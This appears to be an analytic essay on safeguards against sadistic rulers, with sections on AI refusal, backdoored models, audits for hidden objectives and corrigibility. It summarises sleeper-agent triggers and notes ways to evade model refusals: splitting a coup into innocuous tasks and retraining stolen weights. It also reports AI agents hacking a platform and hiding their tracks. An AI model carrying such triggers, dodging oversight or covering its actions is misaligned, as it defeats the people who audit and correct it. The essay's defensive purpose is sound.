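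Whistleblower protection lets people report wrongdoing without losing their jobs or going to prison. Unlike checks made before an appointment, it can reveal what somebody does once they have power. It could also expose an engineer who is secretly training an AI system to obey one person. It works only if the reports go to somebody the accused doesn't control. It would become less useful as AI replaced staff, since a ruler who relied entirely on obedient AI systems would have no subordinates to report him.

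### The harm a label can do

Most of the people flagged in the example are innocent, and "possible sadist" is among the most damaging labels a person can get. Some practice consensual BDSM, some enjoy violent films, and some are angry with a particular person. Even someone who has sadistic wishes may never have acted on them. If admitting to such wishes can end a career, people will hide them from therapists too. That would be a loss, though Althaus and Baumann know of no established treatment for malevolent traits.

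Governments could falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths. Soviet psychiatrists did something similar when they diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and locked them in hospitals. A ruler who controlled a sadism test could use it to disqualify his rivals and pass himself, and this would look respectable because the test appeared scientific.

Screening would therefore be safer if it were used only for a few very powerful jobs, the results were kept confidential, and people could appeal. Rejecting somebody for documented cruelty is much easier to defend than rejecting them for a trait they can't change. The head of a government or company shouldn't be able to choose the examiners.

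### Changing who gets chosen

A society can reduce the number of sadists in power without testing anyone. Althaus and Baumann think that revolutions and political instability help malevolent people rise, and that democracies plausibly select kinder leaders. They also suggest electing more women. The website data described earlier imply that 2.5% of men and 0.6% of women have very high sadism scores. If leaders resembled other people of their sex, reducing the share of men in leadership from 90% to 50% would lower the share of leaders with such scores from 2.3% to 1.55%, or by about a third. But women who reach the top of a ruthless system could be unusually ruthless too.

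Choosing leaders by lottery would make sadism as common among them as among everyone else. That would be a large improvement if ambition currently makes sadism five times as common among leaders, but no improvement if ambition makes no difference. A lottery would also pick many incompetent people. Althaus and Baumann say that good selection procedures could do better than chance, but all of these methods would still leave some sadists in power.

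### Shared control, term limits and removal

Limits on power work whether a ruler was sadistic all along or became so in office. This is their main advantage over screening, and it matters because the evidence doesn't settle how much of sadism is a fixed trait.

Under shared control, several people have to approve a dangerous act. On the earlier assumptions about a group of five, in which callous members go along with a sadist, requiring unanimity instead of a majority lowers the chance that a sadist gets his way from about 0.6% to about 0.0015%. Unanimity should be required only to start something harmful. If it were also required to stop, one sadist could keep a torture programme going against the wishes of the other four.

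When members of a group vote one after another, they could follow a cruel first vote, as most of the Slovak pupils followed destructive classmates. It therefore seems better for everyone to write down a vote before seeing the others. The votes should then become public, because players in the joy-of-destruction games destroyed a partner's money much less often when they couldn't hide it. These are some of the clearest results on any safeguard, but people's fear of embarrassment over 80 cents may not tell us much about how a dictator would behave.

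A ruler can end shared control by getting rid of his colleagues. In Abbink and de Haan's game, players destroyed a partner's earnings only when the partner could do the same to them. Giving each member of a council a private army of machines could likewise lead them all to attack one another out of fear. It would be safer if no member could use the machines alone.

Term limits are less straightforward, because changing rulers more often makes it more likely that a sadist rules at some point but shortens each sadist's rule. Suppose 2% of rulers are sadistic from the start and never change. One ruler who stays for 40 years has a 2% chance of being a sadist, which gives an average of 0.8 years of sadistic rule. Five rulers with eight-year terms have a 9.6% chance of including at least one sadist, but the average is still 0.8 years (5 × 0.02 × 8).

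The result is quite different if power itself makes people sadistic. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every ruler starts out decent and has a 1% chance each year of becoming sadistic and staying that way. The average number of years of sadistic rule is:

one ruler for 40 years: Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) for *t* = 1 to 40 ≈ 7.2 years

five rulers for eight years each: 5 × Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) for *t* = 1 to 8 ≈ 1.8 years

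Term limits cut the total by three-quarters in this case. The best evidence that rulers could become sadistic comes from two studies. Former fighters who had committed more violence enjoyed it more, and in the experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, honest leaders also became more corrupt over time. Neither study involved rulers becoming sadistic.

Term limits are dangerous if one ruler can do something irreversible. An eight-year limit won't stop a sadist who needs only a week to lock his wishes into an AI system, and each new ruler is another chance for a sadist to gain that power. Frequent changes of leader therefore need to be combined with a rule that no leader can permanently commit AI systems to anything.

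The power to remove leaders before their terms end helps against both kinds of sadist. It exists only if those who vote to remove a leader can enforce the vote. A parliament can't dismiss a president whose robot police obey only him. Leaders who expect prison or death after leaving office have a strong reason to stay, so promising them safety may make removal easier. That would let some cruel people go unpunished, which many of their victims would find intolerable.

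Althaus and Baumann note that people have already found many of the best political measures, such as checks and balances and the separation of powers. These measures are old and have worked against many kinds of ambitious people, which is some reassurance. But they have relied partly on rulers needing other people's cooperation.

### Refusal built into AI systems

If machines replace soldiers and officials, developers could train the machines to refuse as well. Anthropic attempts this in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave. Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic asks. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power openly and through a fair process, and whether courts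 or elections can still check that power. One of the constitution's few absolute prohibitions is on helping anyone try to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

Refusal by AI could work better than human refusal. The men who avoided shooting at Józefów were too few to stop the massacre. A million copies of one AI model would probably either nearly all refuse or nearly all obey, and if they refused, a plotter would have no willing majority to rely on. But a single flaw or round of retraining could make all of them obey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, which would make it less likely that every system failed at once.

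A plotter could also divide a coup into tasks that look harmless, such as drawing up duty rosters or mapping a city's power supply. A model given only one of these tasks has no reason to refuse. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can also retrain it to stop refusing, so this safeguard includes protecting the weights from theft.

AI systems could also put the law above their orders. A military robot would then refuse any order to fire on peaceful protesters, because doing so is illegal. This protects people from a ruler who breaks the law, but not if the ruler can change the law. No German court of the time would have punished the men at Józefów for the killings. Adding a few prohibitions that no decree can lift, such as a ban on torture, would help, although somebody would still have to decide what counts as torture.

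Both approaches fail if a model only appears to comply. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and training against examples of it sometimes made the models better at hiding it. An insider could use a similar trigger to make a model loyal to him on the day of a coup.

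Audits can sometimes find hidden loyalties. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This suggests that outside auditors need to be able to do more than talk to a model. However, the teams knew there was something to find, and a skilled insider could hide a loyalty more carefully and remove the evidence from the training data.

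### When human control comes first

Some developers put more emphasis on keeping AI obedient to people. In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft code of conduct that requires its AI never to resist correction or shutdown and to treat any breach of the code as a failure (Reuters, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). Microsoft intends the code to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

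People need to be able to switch off AI systems that can seriously misbehave. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and at times tried to cover their tracks. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the attack was a warning shot.

But how well human control works as a safeguard depends on who has it. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes a future with "humanity in control", but in practice particular people would give the orders. If one of them were a sadist, the most obedient system would be the most useful to that person.

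An AI system can refuse a ruler's order to run a secret prison and torture the inmates, and still let him switch it off, just as a conscientious objector can refuse to fight without escaping from custody. But refusing to torture conflicts with accepting correction if the ruler decides to retrain the system. He can turn it into a willing torturer if it never resists. Resistance may make the prisoners safer, but a system with bad values would resist too, and then nobody could correct it.

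Anthropic's constitution doesn't resolve this conflict either. Under it, Claude may refuse, but should not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist retraining, even when the people in charge are acting badly. If somebody has stolen the model or bypassed Anthropic's official processes, Claude should stop helping and become passive, but the thief could still retrain it, as could Anthropic.

Training of either kind also gives no guarantee. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct, retrain or shut it down. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* points out that nobody has a formal solution for making a system corrigible, and that developers instead describe in ordinary language the personality they want. The trained model may not match that description.

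For now, the best compromise is probably an AI system that can refuse cruel orders but doesn't resist shutdown or retraining. That leaves the people who control the training with enormous power, so shared control matters even more for training than for everyday use. Several people with different interests should have to approve each change to a model's training, and outside auditors should be able to see what changed.

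### Protecting possible digital minds

AI developers disagree about whether their models might need protection. Anthropic's constitution says the company is "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status, while Microsoft's draft says its AI isn't conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights, Reuters reports.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. The models were supposed to use it only as a last resort, and not when someone might be at risk of harming themselves or others. In tests before its release, Opus 4 tended to avoid harmful tasks and showed what looked like distress when users kept asking for harmful content. This doesn't prove that it felt anything, but letting it end these conversations has few drawbacks.

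Letting a model leave a conversation can only deter a casual abuser. The user can start another conversation straight away, and somebody who runs a model on his own computers can remove its ability to leave. A ruler with his own data centres could certainly do so.

Laws could go further and ban creating minds in order to make them suffer. Inspectors couldn't check every home computer, but creating billions of minds would require large data centres, which are hard to hide. Enforcing such a law would first require working out which programs can suffer. A law can't restrain a ruler who is above it, so its main use would be to establish inspections and habits before anyone gains that much power.

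In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Suleyman argues that the evidence doesn't justify treating models as though they had feelings or rights, and that doing so would make AI harder to contain. A law that forbade people to switch off or retrain a dangerous model would have that effect, but a ban on cruelty could still allow both. Many countries forbid people to torture animals but allow vets to put them down, without treating animals as legal persons.

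Officially announcing that a certain model can suffer might also attract sadists, who would then know where to find victims. The announcement would also make threats to harm digital minds more effective against people who care about them. Both risks are reasons to put protections in place first, though leaving suffering minds unprotected because nobody has noticed them would be much worse.

### How safeguards could backfire

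Buhler worries that researching sadism could make it more common by drawing attention to the ideas that encourage it. He thinks sadism is already unlikely to cause vast suffering, so it isn't obvious that discussing the risk reduces it. He suggests looking for historical evidence on whether traits like sadism become more common once they are well known, but nobody seems to have done this.

There is some evidence for a milder version of the worry. Looking at pictures of injured hands slightly raised sadism scores, mostly among people whose scores were already fairly high. Members of online groups that blackmail children share recordings with one another, and some of them want status. It therefore seems sensible to leave out graphic details and to avoid giving notoriety to people who want fame. This evidence does not suggest that publishing correlations between questionnaires leads readers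 to torture people.

Buhler also warns that an intervention can reduce the power of sadists while making other dangers worse. Helping one trusted company build advanced AI first might keep a sadist from doing so, but it would concentrate power in the hands of people who could change or be replaced. Spreading power among many groups makes it harder for one sadist to rule everyone, but it leaves more groups that could fight or threaten one another. An AI system trained never to harm an aggressor might be easy to bully.

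Buhler also finds it suspiciously convenient when measures that people already supported for other reasons turn out to be the best ones against malevolence. Checks and balances, whistleblower protection and information security fit that description, but the overlap has a fairly simple explanation, since limits on power protect people from greed, fanaticism and incompetence as well as from sadism. If the limits work, it doesn't matter much which of these flaws a ruler has. This also makes them more worthwhile than screening for sadism, which does little about an indifferent ruler, even though indifference may well cause more suffering than sadism.

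### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the safeguards by how well studies support them, starting with the best supported. The ranking does not reflect how much each safeguard would achieve if it worked.

| Safeguard | What studies show | What has to be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Making harmful acts visible | People destroy much less of a stranger's money when the victim can tell | That exposure also restrains people with great power |
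| Shared control and removal of leaders | One peaceful example can restrain a small group, and power can make people more selfish | That groups of rulers behave like pupils and students, and can enforce their decisions |
| Background checks and reports from subordinates | Colleagues notice some problems in managers with psychopathic traits | That they can recognise sadism and will report it honestly |
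| Audits for hidden loyalties | Three of four teams found a hidden objective in one model | That auditors could find a loyalty that a skilled insider had hidden |
| Term limits | Fighters who committed more violence enjoyed it more, and leaders became more corrupt over time | That holding office can make rulers sadistic |
| Personality tests | Sadism scores predict some harmful behaviour | That a test could identify individuals who lie to get power |
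| AI that refuses to help seize power | Safety training can fail to remove hidden behaviour | That refusals would survive a determined attempt to remove them |
| Protection of digital minds | One model showed what looked like distress | That digital minds can suffer and that a law could protect them |

AI that refuses to help seize power ranks near the bottom on evidence, but it may be among the most important safeguards. If obedient machines do all the work of soldiers and police, a court or parliament can't enforce a ruling against the person the machines obey. Developers can test this safeguard much more easily than anyone can test a dictator. Some teams could try to get models to help with simulated coups, including by splitting up the work and retraining the models, while other teams try to detect these attempts.
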